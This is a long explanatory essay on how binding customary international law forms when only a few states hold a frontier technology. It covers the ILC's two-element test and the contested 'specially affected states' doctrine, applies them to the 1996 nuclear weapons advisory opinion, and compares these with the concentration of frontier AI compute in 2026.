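# How binding international rules form when only a few actors hold a frontier technology, from nuclear weapons to AI

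## How international rules become binding

International law is the body of rules that governs how states deal with one another. There is no world parliament to enact it, so states make most of it themselves, partly by agreeing to written treaties and partly by following a regular practice until they come to regard it as legally required or permitted. Lawyers call the unwritten part customary international law, or custom. Nearly every state has acted on most of the subjects that custom covers. For example, nearly every state has borders, ambassadors and foreign visitors, and in dealing with them has had the chance to show what it thinks the rules are.

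Frontier technologies are different because a few states supply almost all the conduct from which a customary rule could grow. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Only the Soviet Union and the United States could launch satellites when the UN first laid down principles for outer space. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American, build the most capable AI models. International lawyers have argued since the 1960s over whether supplying almost all the conduct lets a few states make law for everyone else. Understanding that argument requires knowing how custom differs from other kinds of international promise and what it takes to prove that a customary rule exists.

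### Treaty, custom and voluntary commitment

A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds only the states that have joined it. Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, for example, required neighbouring states that could not agree on how to divide the seabed to use a line equally distant from both coasts, unless there were special circumstances. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to draw such lines with West Germany, which would have received a small share because its coast curves inwards. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, so the treaty did not bind it to Article 6. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore had to argue that the equidistance rule had become customary law. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that it had not.

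Customary rules bind even states that never signed a treaty. One such rule is state immunity, which bars the courts of one state from judging the sovereign acts of another. In a dispute with Germany, Italy argued that immunity did not cover what armed forces do during an armed conflict. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2012 after examining what states had done and claimed, including their court judgments, their statutes and the immunity they had asserted abroad. The main way for a state to escape a customary rule is to become a "persistent objector" by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is still forming.

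A voluntary commitment raises expectations without creating a legal duty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish their frameworks for assessing and containing severe risks from their most capable models. A company that broke this promise would look bad and might face consequences from regulators or customers, but it would not have broken international law. If governments later repeat such a promise, write it into their statutes and begin to insist on it as a legal obligation, a rule of customary international law may begin to form.

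### The two-element test

The standard account of how to tell whether a customary rule exists comes from the International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts that helps codify and develop international law. Its sixteen conclusions are not themselves binding. In *Identification of customary international law* (2019), the UN General Assembly resolution that carries their text, states only took note of the conclusions and encouraged people to circulate them. The Commission acknowledges that the weight of its work depends above all on how states receive it. Still, states and international courts generally use the method the conclusions describe.

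Under Conclusion 2, a customary rule exists where there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Each element must be established separately, since otherwise any regular behaviour would be proof of its own legality. Conduct that nobody regards as legally required or permitted is only a usage, and a belief about the law with no conduct behind it is what the International Law Commission calls "mere aspiration". The same document can be evidence of both elements, as when a national court grants a foreign state immunity and explains that international law obliges it to do so.

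State practice includes diplomatic protests, statutes and court judgments as well as physical acts such as moving a warship, and none of these ranks above the others in the abstract. Deliberately not acting can also count. A state's practice has to be considered as a whole, which can change the result. In the dispute over immunity, one judgment of the Greek supreme court supported Italy's position, but a special Greek court and the Greek government had taken the opposite view, so the International Court of Justice counted Greek practice against Italy's position.

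Conclusion 8 requires that practice be general, meaning "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". The International Law Commission deliberately left this vague and declined to name a number of states, because occasions to act vary so much. All states conduct diplomacy, so a rule about diplomacy may need very wide support, while on other matters there will be less practice to find. The states taking part should also be representative, meaning that they reflect the various interests at stake, the various regions of the world, or both.

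A practice is consistent if it shows a visible pattern. In 1951 the International Court of Justice refused to treat ten miles as the general limit for closing off bays, because some states used that limit and others used a different one. The Court does not require perfect obedience. A government that breaks a rule but denies doing so, or claims an exception within the rule, indirectly supports the rule. The Court reasoned along these lines when Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s. A practice does not have to last for any set period, but some time must pass, because the International Law Commission rejects "instant custom".

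*Opinio juris*, the subject of Conclusion 9, is the harder element to identify. States must follow the practice "with a sense of legal right or obligation". The Commission gives the red carpet as an example of a practice that fails this test. Governments almost always roll one out for visiting heads of state, but they do so out of courtesy, and nobody thinks a host who didn't would owe the guest reparations. When Portugal claimed a right to move armed forces across Indian territory to reach its enclaves there, it argued that the authorities had always given permission. The Court answered that this did not establish a right, because the authorities had always been free to refuse.

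The clearest evidence of what a government believes about the law is an express public statement. Legal opinions, military manuals and protests at the conduct of others also help. As a rule of thumb, the International Law Commission says that practice is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or places a heavy burden on it. Conversely, when a state does what suits it anyway, its conduct is very weak evidence of a legal conviction, a point that matters for powerful technologies.

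States in a position to react to a practice must have understood it as lawful, just as the states engaging in it must. They can show this by what they say and sometimes by staying silent. They need not be unanimous. The Commission looks for broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, and a practice is not law if states are deeply divided over whether it is.

### From treaty text or UN resolution to custom

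A widely supported treaty or resolution is not automatically customary law. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 11, a treaty cannot create custom by its own force, though its rules may come to match customary ones. The Commission distinguishes the ways this happens by their timing. Sometimes the custom is older than the treaty. In Article 1 of the 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, which suggests they thought the rule already existed.

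Sometimes negotiators write a rule into a treaty while the custom behind it is still emerging. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea included the exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which the coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. In 1985 the International Court of Justice found that state practice had made the zone part of customary law, even though the convention was not yet in force. In other cases the treaty comes first. The drafters of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare set out to revise the existing laws of war rather than only record custom, but the Regulations later became customary law.

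The Danish and Dutch case against West Germany failed on all of these routes. The experts who drafted Article 6 had proposed equidistance with considerable hesitation and partly as an experiment, so the article did not record an existing custom or complete the formation of a new one. The Court set aside several examples of practice after 1958 because the states concerned might only have been carrying out their treaty obligations. It said that practice would have been enough if it had been "both extensive and virtually uniform", including that of states whose interests were "specially affected". Capability holders have since relied heavily on that last phrase.

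The Court set those examples aside because a treaty already explains why its parties obey it among themselves, so their behaviour proves little about custom. The more telling evidence is how parties treat states outside the treaty, and how those states behave. The Court's reasoning therefore leaves less evidence of custom as a treaty approaches universal membership, because fewer states remain outside it.

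Under Conclusion 12, a UN General Assembly resolution cannot, of itself, create a customary rule, even though every UN member has a vote there. Most resolutions are not legally binding. They generally receive less legal scrutiny than treaty texts, and governments often vote for political reasons. A simpler objection seems to me decisive within the terms of the test, which is that if a vote were enough, the practice element would no longer be required.

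A resolution can still be good evidence of what states accept as law. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide "is a crime under international law", wording which suggests that the states voting for it thought they were stating existing law. But in its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that the Assembly's resolutions condemning nuclear weapons fell short of establishing *opinio juris*, noting that many states had voted against several of them or abstained. The weight of a resolution therefore depends on its exact words, the debate before the vote, the explanations governments gave and the size of the majority. According to the International Law Commission, even a unanimous text is not evidence of custom if state practice is absent, inconsistent or different from what the text says.

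### If only three states can act

Suppose that only three states can test a certain technology, and that all three warn other governments before each test. Whether this counts as a general practice may depend on which states are counted. Three is a negligible share of the UN's 193 members, but it includes every state that has ever had occasion to give such a warning.

The International Law Commission partly supports both ways of counting. It says the participating states should include those that have had a chance to apply the rule, which favours counting three out of three. But the participants should also represent the interests at stake, and the three may well share an interest in keeping their freedom of action that the other 190 do not.

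The 190 states without the technology do not create practice simply by failing to test it, because only deliberate abstention counts. They can still protest, vote and issue declarations, and these verbal acts are also practice. Much of the dispute is about how much weight such acts should have against the actions of the few states that hold the technology.

The International Law Commission says in a footnote that a relatively small number of states might be enough to create a customary rule if both their practice and the inaction of other states are generally accepted as law. The rule would then depend less on how many states act and more on widespread *opinio juris*, or acceptance of the practice as law. An Australian federal court that the Commission cites did not rule out establishing custom from a small number of instances, but thought it would be harder with fewer instances.

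Three states that hold the technology could also create a narrower rule without help from others. Conclusion 16, in the text annexed by the UN General Assembly, allows for particular custom, which applies only among a limited number of states that accept it among themselves. Such a rule would not bind a fourth state that later acquired the technology unless that state accepted it too, so it is no substitute for a general rule.

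### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes close to this imagined case. The research institute Epoch AI measures who holds it partly by computing power, or compute, which developers need in vast amounts to train and run their models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. Figures for China are rough, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's compute at the end of 2025.

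The picture by developer is just as narrow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five leading companies and laboratories at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
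| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All five are American or have American parent companies, though Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom. The amounts are a year old and will be far too low by now, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

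Compute is only an input, but measures of capability show a similar pattern. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that American developers had built every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025. Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to fourteen months. In November 2026, the analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a commentary in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

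Many AI developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the models. In data from the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed models. That lead is far shorter than in the nuclear case, in which most states have gone without the weapon for eighty years.

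Whether a rule can become custom therefore depends heavily on how it is worded. If it covers the most capable models in existence, only one or two states will have relevant practice at any moment, and only their governments' actions will count, since what companies do is not in itself state practice. If it covers models above some fixed level of capability, the number of states with relevant practice could grow quickly, perhaps within a year of the first such model.

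## Which states count as specially affected

If only three of the UN's 193 members have a technology, their lawyers can argue that the three are "specially affected" by any rule about it, and that their conduct therefore counts for more than that of other states. The other 190 could also claim to be specially affected if what the three do might harm them. Lawyers have used the term for more than fifty years without agreeing on which states it describes.

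### Where the phrase comes from

The term "specially affected" comes from the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), in which Denmark and the Netherlands tried to hold West Germany to the equidistance rule. The three governments had drawn their boundaries close to shore mainly by equidistance, in agreements of 1964 and 1965. Further out, the method worked badly for West Germany because its coast curves inward, so lines drawn from the two ends lean towards each other and soon meet. West Germany would have received a rough triangle of seabed with its tip pointing out to sea, although all three coasts were of similar length. It asked instead for a share in proportion to its coastline.

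The Court accepted neither side's rule and told the three governments to negotiate a boundary on equitable principles. The judgment passed by eleven votes to six, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

The phrase appears where the Court asked whether the treaty's equidistance rule had become custom since 1958. In paragraph 73, the Court suggested that very wide and representative membership of a treaty might be enough to turn its rule into custom, even after a short time, "provided it included that of States whose interests were specially affected". In paragraph 74, it applied the same condition to state practice, which also had to be extensive and virtually uniform. Both passages concern how quickly custom can form. The convention had been in force for less than five years, and a count of its members could mislead if many of them had nothing at stake. The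 legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2018) points out in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* that seven landlocked states, including Nepal and Switzerland, had joined this treaty about dividing the seabed.

The claim that equidistance was customary law failed for other reasons. The Court called the number of ratifications respectable but hardly sufficient. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but more than half the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon would be, and the Court saw no evidence that the rest felt legally bound. Nearly all the boundaries also lay between facing coasts, where equidistance divides the area equally, while this dispute was between neighbours on the same coast.

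Mohamed Thahir Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, reads the judgment as holding that the rule lacked support from the specially affected states, meaning those with adjacent coastlines. The Court's remark about facing coasts comes close to that, but the Court never listed the specially affected states or found that their practice was missing. Sulaiman also notes that the Court introduced the phrase itself and that none of the three parties had argued for it. This may help explain why the judgment doesn't define it.

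The Court gave one clue about which states count as specially affected when it made allowance for landlocked states, which had no interest in joining the convention. Judge Lachs, who dissented, counted 26 landlocked states among the 130 then in existence. If every state with a coast was specially affected, the group had 104 members, or four-fifths of all states.

The Court also required only that practice *include* that of the specially affected states. It did not say that their practice weighs more than that of other states, though the phrase is often used in later arguments to claim that it does. Heller found that neither the Court nor legal scholars had ever developed the doctrine systematically, which has left governments considerable freedom to define it themselves.

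### The states with the most practice

The United States has used experience to determine which states are specially affected. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, argued in a large 2005 study of the customary rules of armed conflict that the answer depends on the subject. For blinding laser weapons, the group included the states developing them. For humanitarian relief, it included the states whose people needed aid and those that often provided it.

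Two senior American government lawyers, John Bellinger and William Haynes, replied in 2007, objecting that the Red Cross study gave the practice of states with "relatively little history of participation in armed conflicts" the same weight as that of states with long and deep experience. In their view, a state qualified only if it had a "distinctive history" of participation, not merely because it had fought a war. Louise Doswald-Beck, one of the study's editors, recalled that its steering committee and experts had already discussed giving more weight to states often at war, the United States in particular, and that most opposed it.

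The Pentagon repeated the American position in its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, but added that "occupying or occupied" states might also qualify. Heller notes that the manual does not explain how an occupied state could have a distinctive history of occupation in any quantitative sense. An occupied state surely qualifies because of what another state did to it, so even the manual leaves some room for harm as a test.

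Theodor Meron, a scholar of the law of war, had given a similar list of examples in 1996: "nuclear powers, other major military powers, and occupying and occupied states". The United States quoted the passage to the International Law Commission in 2018. Meron's test in that passage was whether a state has a record of statements, practice and policy on the matter at hand. On the law of neutrality, he thought Switzerland had more to teach than states with no policy of neutrality. The Swiss example does not fit Sulaiman's description of Meron as one of those who reserve the status for the most powerful states.

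One sensible reason for this reading is that states that regularly engage in an activity have met its difficult cases and written policies for them, so a rule that ignored their experience might not work. But ordinary counting already gives them credit for this experience. The international lawyer Michael Akehurst argued in 1976 that some states influence custom more than others because their practice is more frequent or better publicised, not because it is intrinsically more important. If Akehurst was right, giving extra weight to experience counts the same acts twice.

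Apartheid is a harder problem for the American reading. No state had more experience of practising it than South Africa, so a test of experience would make South Africa the state most specially affected by a rule against apartheid. Samoa raised this example before the International Court of Justice in 1995 and observed that the world had not waited for South Africa to agree. According to Heller, South Africa never claimed to be specially affected and at most presented itself as a persistent objector. Defenders of the American reading can reply that one state's opposition need not stop a rule from forming, which raises the separate question of whether specially affected states have a veto. But under their test, the main offender's conduct would still be the best evidence of what the law is.

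### The states with the most at stake

The Court's wording suggests a different test, because it refers to states whose *interests* are affected, and a state can have a lot at stake in a practice it never engages in. In a 1974 dispute over fishing limits, Judge de Castro regarded Iceland as specially affected because its economy depended almost entirely on fish. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific country that may disappear under a rising sea, is an obvious candidate on climate change, though it has done almost nothing to cause it.

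Sienho Yee, who worked on the question for the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, an intergovernmental body, argues that such states may have to carry a heavier burden than others under the rule, so their concerns deserve special consideration. This is a better argument than the one from experience because it explains why their acceptance should matter as well as their knowledge.

However, a state can have a lot at stake without being a victim. The legal scholar Hugh Thirlway has noted that a state with nuclear weapons has more to lose from a ban on using them than a state without any. Applying the test therefore requires a choice between measuring what a state would lose under the proposed rule and measuring what it would suffer without one. The two measures can identify opposite groups of states as specially affected, and the 1969 judgment does not specify which to use.

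The nuclear case also shows how broadly the test can be read. In their dissents from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, Judges Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen rejected the idea that only the states with the bomb were specially affected. Shahabuddeen reasoned that the weapon could destroy every state, so the consequences of its use mattered rather than who owned it. On that view all states are equally affected, so none is *specially* affected and only the ordinary test for custom applies.

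That may well be the right answer for nuclear weapons. Several scholars already accept it for subjects such as diplomatic relations and the law of treaties, where practically every state has the same kind of interest. But a test based on stakes can single out states only if there is a way to compare degrees of harm. The comparison is fairly easy for Tuvalu and much harder for a risk that every state shares but none has experienced.

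Apartheid is also awkward for this reading, because most of its victims lived inside South Africa under a government that did not represent them. A doctrine based on comparing the interests of states does not obviously account for them.

### Both sides of a relationship

Many activities involve two groups of states with different interests, and a third reading counts both groups as specially affected. Foreign investment is the usual example. Tullio Treves, a former judge and expert on the law of the sea, wrote that custom on investment requires the practice of both the main investor states and the main states that receive the money. On this approach, investor states could not create a duty to compensate their companies simply by demanding compensation from one another's governments. The host states would also have to accept the duty.

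This seems to me the best of the three readings because it gives weight to experience without letting the experienced side speak for everyone. It also fits the general requirement that practice should represent the various interests at stake.

In the fishing dispute of 1974, two judges found specially affected states on opposite sides. Iceland had extended its fishing limits far out to sea, and Britain and West Germany, whose fleets worked those waters, took it to court. Judge de Castro pointed to Iceland's dependence on fish, while Judge Petrén pointed to the states whose fishing was under threat. Those states had protested constantly, which for Petrén meant that the proposed rule lacked acceptance by the states whose interests it affected.

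If both groups count and they disagree, no new rule forms and the older law stays in place. Who benefits depends on what the older law was. At sea, it allowed states to fish freely outside the coastal state's zone, so deadlock benefited the foreign fleets. A more recent claim is that a state may use force against an armed group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group itself. Traditionally, such force was lawful only if that country was responsible for the group's attacks, so deadlock protects that country rather than the state that wants to use force.

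Often no older rule covers a new technology. In its 2018 comments, the United States relied on the principle, from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, that states are free to act where no legal restriction exists. Under that principle, a deadlock over a new technology leaves the states that have it free to carry on, even if everyone agrees that the states without it are specially affected too.

Deadlocks sometimes end. The exclusive economic zone became customary law although the major maritime powers opposed it at first. Weaker states can start a customary rule, but this one could not form until the stronger states accepted it.

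### What governments asked for in 2018

When the International Law Commission was writing its conclusions on custom, the 2014 draft included a provision on specially affected states. Michael Wood, who led the project, later decided to drop it and cover the subject in the commentary instead. The version that the Commission adopted in 2016, which went to governments in January 2017, called these states' practice "an important factor" and used the term "specially affected" only in a footnote.

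Twelve written submissions had arrived by 13 February 2018, one of them on behalf of five Nordic countries. None came from an African government. In the collection that the UN General Assembly circulated, four governments asked for more on the doctrine:

| Government | What it asked for | Which states it had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A conclusion requiring extensive and virtually uniform practice, including among specially affected states | States "particularly involved" in the activity |
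| Israel | A requirement of both practice and *opinio juris* from these states, with significantly greater weight for both | States "affected the most" |
| Netherlands | The same requirement in the conclusions themselves, with greater weight | No definition |
| China | A fuller commentary giving their practice and *opinio juris* more consideration | Any country with a concrete interest in the field and actual influence over its rules |

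Israel went furthest, arguing that a failure to find any practice by specially affected states should itself be evidence that there is no rule. If the specially affected states are those that hold the capability, other governments would find it very hard to establish a rule before the holders had acted. The Netherlands wanted nearly the same legal effect but did not say which states would benefit, a large gap in a proposal to give some states greater weight than others.

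China's comment requires a specially affected state to have both a concrete interest in the rules and actual influence over them. It sounds the most generous because it covers countries "big or small, rich or poor, or strong or weak", and Sulaiman welcomes it as inclusive. But the influence requirement makes power matter to some extent, even though the comment rules it out as a test. Tuvalu, for example, has as concrete an interest in sea level as any country, but might not have enough influence to qualify.

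The American comments are hard to reconcile. The United States objected to another draft conclusion, which would have reduced the weight of a state's practice if that practice varied, because giving one state's practice less weight than another's seemed inconsistent with sovereign equality. Yet on specially affected states, it stressed that states particularly involved in an activity are likely to have practice "of a significantly greater quantity and quality". It could fairly answer that a greater quantity of practice is more evidence, but judging the quality of practice by a state's experience does look like ranking states.

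The Commission was also divided. Dire Tladi, a South African member, criticized the concept, but another member said in a 2018 debate that it was not "particularly problematic".

The final version, the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), gave the governments part of what they wanted. The commentary now uses the term "specially affected" in its main text and calls these states' participation "an indispensable factor to be taken into account". The conclusions still do not mention these states, and the passage on them in the commentary does not mention greater weight. The Commission added that the term should not be taken to refer to "the relative power of States".

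In 1969 the Court made it an indispensable requirement that practice include that of specially affected states, but the Commission makes it indispensable only to consider how far those states have taken part. Under the Commission's weaker test, someone could find that few of them had taken part and still, at least in principle, conclude that a rule exists.

The International Law Commission defines specially affected states as those particularly involved in the activity *or* those that the supposed rule is most likely to concern. The definition therefore covers states with a lot of practice and can also cover states with a lot at stake. Its examples include both sides of a relationship, pairing coastal states with the flag states where ships are registered, and capital-exporting states with the states that receive investment. The Commission has therefore ruled out power alone as a qualification,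 but not experience, which powerful states tend to have more of. The International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, took a similar position in 2000. It said that major powers need not take part in every practice for it to become custom, but acknowledged that they will often be specially affected because their interests are so extensive.

### Affected states and affecting states

Heller thinks the doctrine of specially affected states could work against the United States, which has backed it. American officials have used the doctrine to claim a privileged role for powerful countries, mostly in the Global North. Heller concludes that a theoretically coherent version would instead give states in the Global South, the poorer and historically less powerful countries, significant power over the formation of custom, because they are often the ones affected. For example, they face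 the largest number of asylum claims, and weaker states are more vulnerable to the use of military force.

A country on the receiving end of drone strikes can have practice that counts even if it has never carried one out, provided that words such as protests and speeches qualify. The International Law Commission says they do. So does the United States, which told the UN in 2014 that practice can include physical acts, verbal acts and, in some circumstances, inaction. A government that accepts this cannot easily dismiss another state's protests as mere talk.

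Heller's conclusion is harder to apply than to defend. Researchers can find documents on Western practice more easily than on the practice of poorer countries, and a protest that nobody can find will not help prove a rule. Heller also concedes that if special status rests on experience, northern states may have an advantage because most of them have existed for longer. The Global South therefore gains most if lawyers focus on the effects of a practice and Global South governments also publish their legal views, which many of them seldom do.

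In *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018), Shelly Aviv Yeini uses more precise terms, separating states affected by a practice from "affecting" states, whose conduct causes the effects. In the North Sea these were the same states, since each government that drew a boundary was also affected by it. With many technologies they are different states, as when an affecting state tests a weapon in the atmosphere and the affected state lies downwind.

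On this reading, Bellinger and Haynes were mostly describing affecting states. There can be good reasons to study what such states do. The Dutch scholar Harry Post has argued that for a rule on sophisticated weapons, the practice of the few states technically able to make them may be enough, while a rule on chemical weapons needs the practice of many more. But this argument rests on capability, so it needs a justification other than the Court's words about affected interests.

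### Weaker states claim the status

Some governments in the Global South have begun to use the doctrine themselves. In the proceedings on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence, the African Union argued that former colonies were specially affected by the rules at issue because they had been victims of colonialism. Sulaiman says former colonies could also make this claim about the return of cultural objects taken under colonial rule.

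In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised Britain to end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Sulaiman believes that the African Union's declarations significantly influenced the outcome. Even if they did, the Court did not adopt the African Union's argument about specially affected states, so Mauritius's success is weak evidence that the doctrine has changed.

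In the advisory proceedings on climate change, Pakistan built on the African Union's argument. It cited the 1969 judgment and maintained that specially affected states are not only the powerful ones. The proceedings were a promising place to argue this because they dealt expressly with harm to small island states, and some states are plainly more exposed to climate change than others.

According to Sulaiman, the Court did not take up Pakistan's argument in its opinion of July 2025. It did distinguish between specially affected states and non-injured states, but only "as concerns the availability of remedies". Remedies belong to the law of state responsibility, which governs who may claim what after a state breaks a rule. Being specially affected in this sense may help an island state obtain a remedy for a breach, but it does not give that state's practice extra weight in determining what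 the rule is.

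## Whether capability holders can block a rule: nuclear weapons

Lawyers disagree about which states are specially affected and what legal effect that status has. There are four different claims about its effect, and governments often shift between them. The choice among these claims matters most when the states that hold a weapon oppose a rule against it, and nuclear weapons are the obvious test. In 1995 the United States and Britain told the International Court of Justice that no such rule could form without the nuclear states. Since 2017, those states have also faced a treaty that bans the weapons outright.

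### Four claims about legal weight

The most common claim is that a customary rule needs the support of specially affected states, though their support is not enough by itself. Yeini's *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* treats this as the orthodox reading of the 1969 judgment. The International Law Association took the same view in 2000, saying that a practice cannot become general custom if important actors do not accept it. The 2005 Red Cross study added that most other states must at least acquiesce, even if they never take part in the practice.

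The claim has also affected debates outside the law of war. Developing countries once argued that custom already barred any state from mining the deep seabed on its own. The legal scholar Dennis Arrow replied in 1981 that the supposed rule lacked a "qualitative consensus among the specially affected states".

If a rule needs the support of capability holders, there must also be a standard for how many of them have to give it. A commentator quoted by Yeini holds that several objectors can block a rule but that one objector does not necessarily block it. Heller treats specially affected states as equals, so a majority of them would have to support the rule.

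A milder claim is that the practice of these states carries more weight than that of others. Israel and the Netherlands asked for this extra weight in 2018, but neither quantified it.

A much bolder claim is that their support is *sufficient*, so that a handful of states could make law for everyone. Heller attributes this view to Hugh Thirlway, who wrote in 1972. The international lawyer Bin Cheng came close to it, arguing that a rule had definitely formed once "all the States that really matter" in an area had embraced it without effective opposition. He did not explain what would make opposition effective.

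The most extreme claim is that any one specially affected state can veto a rule. Few people defend this openly. In 1995 the United States referred to objection by the nuclear "states", which left open whether one state's objection would be enough. Heller thinks the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* is even more uncompromising.

In one historical case, Britain appeared to veto a rule that warships could not search neutral merchant ships sailing in convoy. Practically all the continental European powers had accepted the rule, but Britain kept it from becoming general. Heller points out that Britain could do this because it had the strongest navy and was willing to use it. Modern law restricts the use of force, so it gives no state the same means of blocking a rule.

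### The arguments of 1995

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court voted thirteen to one to answer (United Nations, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1996). Japan's Judge Oda, who voted against, objected that UN members had no meaningful consensus behind the request, which followed years of failed efforts to agree on a convention against using the weapons (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, 1996).

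The United States wrote that customary law "could not be created over the objection of the nuclear weapon ...", whose interests it said were the most specially affected. Britain widened this group slightly to include states with nuclear weapons stationed on their territory. Heller suggests that Britain may simply have wanted more states' objections to count.

A state's support for a ban on nuclear weapons is weak evidence of a legal conviction if the state has no such weapons and wants none, because the ban requires little of it. But many non-nuclear states have given up the option of building nuclear weapons.

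The opposing case began with UN General Assembly resolution 1653 of 24 November 1961, which declared that using nuclear weapons violated the UN Charter and was a crime against mankind and civilization. The vote was 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions, so just over half of the participating states were in favour. The nuclear states were divided, with the United States, Britain and France voting against the resolution and the Soviet Union voting for it.

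The Assembly later adopted many similar resolutions. The United States replied that these resolutions could declare existing custom only if the states most directly affected had recognised it, and that most nuclear states had not.

Supporters of a ban reasonably replied that the resolutions only applied the existing laws of war to a new weapon. If those laws already prohibited the weapon's effects, a government could not repeal them by voting against the resolutions.

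They also pointed out that no state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. If the holders had refrained because they believed the law required it, they would have made the rule themselves, and even someone who thinks holders can veto a rule would have to accept it. The nuclear states denied that this was why they had refrained. They said that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen.

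### What the Court held

The International Court of Justice (1996) found no customary rule that specifically banned nuclear weapons (paragraphs 64 to 73). It observed that states were "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years of non-use expressed a legal conviction, so it could not find one. Heller says the Court ignored the argument from non-use, which is not quite right, because the Court did answer it, though only in a few lines.

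The Court accepted that a series of resolutions can show a legal conviction gradually forming, but it counted the negative votes and abstentions against these. It also reasoned that the Assembly would not have needed to apply the general laws of war to nuclear weapons step by step in the 1961 resolution if a specific ban had already existed.

Then, in paragraph 73, the Court said that tension between a "nascent *opinio juris*" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was holding back the emergence of a customary ban. The *opinio juris* was visible in the large majorities that asked every year for a treaty against use. Deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

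The Court's reference to deterrence can be read in two ways. The Court may have been implicitly accepting the American and British argument. Only nuclear powers can practise nuclear deterrence, so if deterrence held back the rule, those powers were responsible. Or the Court may have been applying the ordinary test for custom, under which a practice is not general if a substantial number of states openly follow a contrary one.

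Heller finds the first interpretation possible but unconvincing, and doubts that anyone can know exactly what the paragraph means. The second fits the text better. The Court did not call any state specially affected in these paragraphs, and it mentioned the negative votes without considering who had cast them. Later in the opinion, it attributed the policy of deterrence to "an appreciable section of the international community", which seems to mean a wider group than five governments.

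If that is correct, the opinion supports none of the four claims. No ban formed while most of the nuclear powers and many of their allies opposed it, and the ordinary test would have led to the same result.

The Court found that no rule specifically banned or authorised nuclear weapons, and that the general laws of war applied to them. It said that using them would generally break those laws, but it could not conclude definitively whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

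BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, thought the Court's 1996 opinion seemed to treat only the nuclear states as specially affected. In its view, the Court widened the group in 2016 when it noted that the Marshall Islands, a former site of American nuclear tests, had "special reasons for concern" about disarmament. This passing remark is weak support for that conclusion, because the Court rejected the Marshall Islands' cases without reaching the merits and made no finding about how customary law forms.

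### Whose practice the judges counted

The Court's American vice-president, Schwebel (1996), gave the fullest defence of the nuclear states in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*. He wrote that over fifty years they had built and deployed the weapons at vast expense, kept them ready to launch around the clock, and threatened to use them in a few crises. They had also affirmed that the law entitled them to do so. He stressed that these states were the five permanent members of the Security Council, that their allies supported them, and that together they represented most of the world's military and economic power and a large share of its people.

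Schwebel drew a more modest conclusion from this practice than the rhetoric suggests. He wrote that it would be too much to say that other states' acquiescence had made nuclear weapons lawful, but that it did "abort the birth or survival of *opinio juris* to the contrary". He was therefore claiming that such practice could block a rule against nuclear weapons, without claiming that it could create a rule permitting them.

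Schwebel was also unimpressed by the growing majorities in the Assembly, which he attributed partly to the growth in UN membership. He thought that repeating a resolution against steady and significant opposition was a mark of its failure. In the Marshall Islands' case against India, Cançado Trindade took the opposite approach. His *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2016) traces the resolutions from 1961 onwards as evidence of *opinio juris*. Schwebel has the stronger argument about a specific ban, because another vote in which the same states vote no shows that the disagreement persists.

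His appeal to military and economic power is harder to defend, and he did not need it. In 1961, 46 of 101 states declined to support the resolution, which is a deep division even if every state counts equally.

Shi (1996), a judge from China, itself a nuclear power, voted for every part of the Court's answer but argued in *Declaration of Judge Shi* that it had given too much weight to deterrence. He noted that the international community had more than 185 states, all equal in law, and that those relying on deterrence were not a large proportion of them. Their material power, he argued, gave the Court no reason to emphasise their practice.

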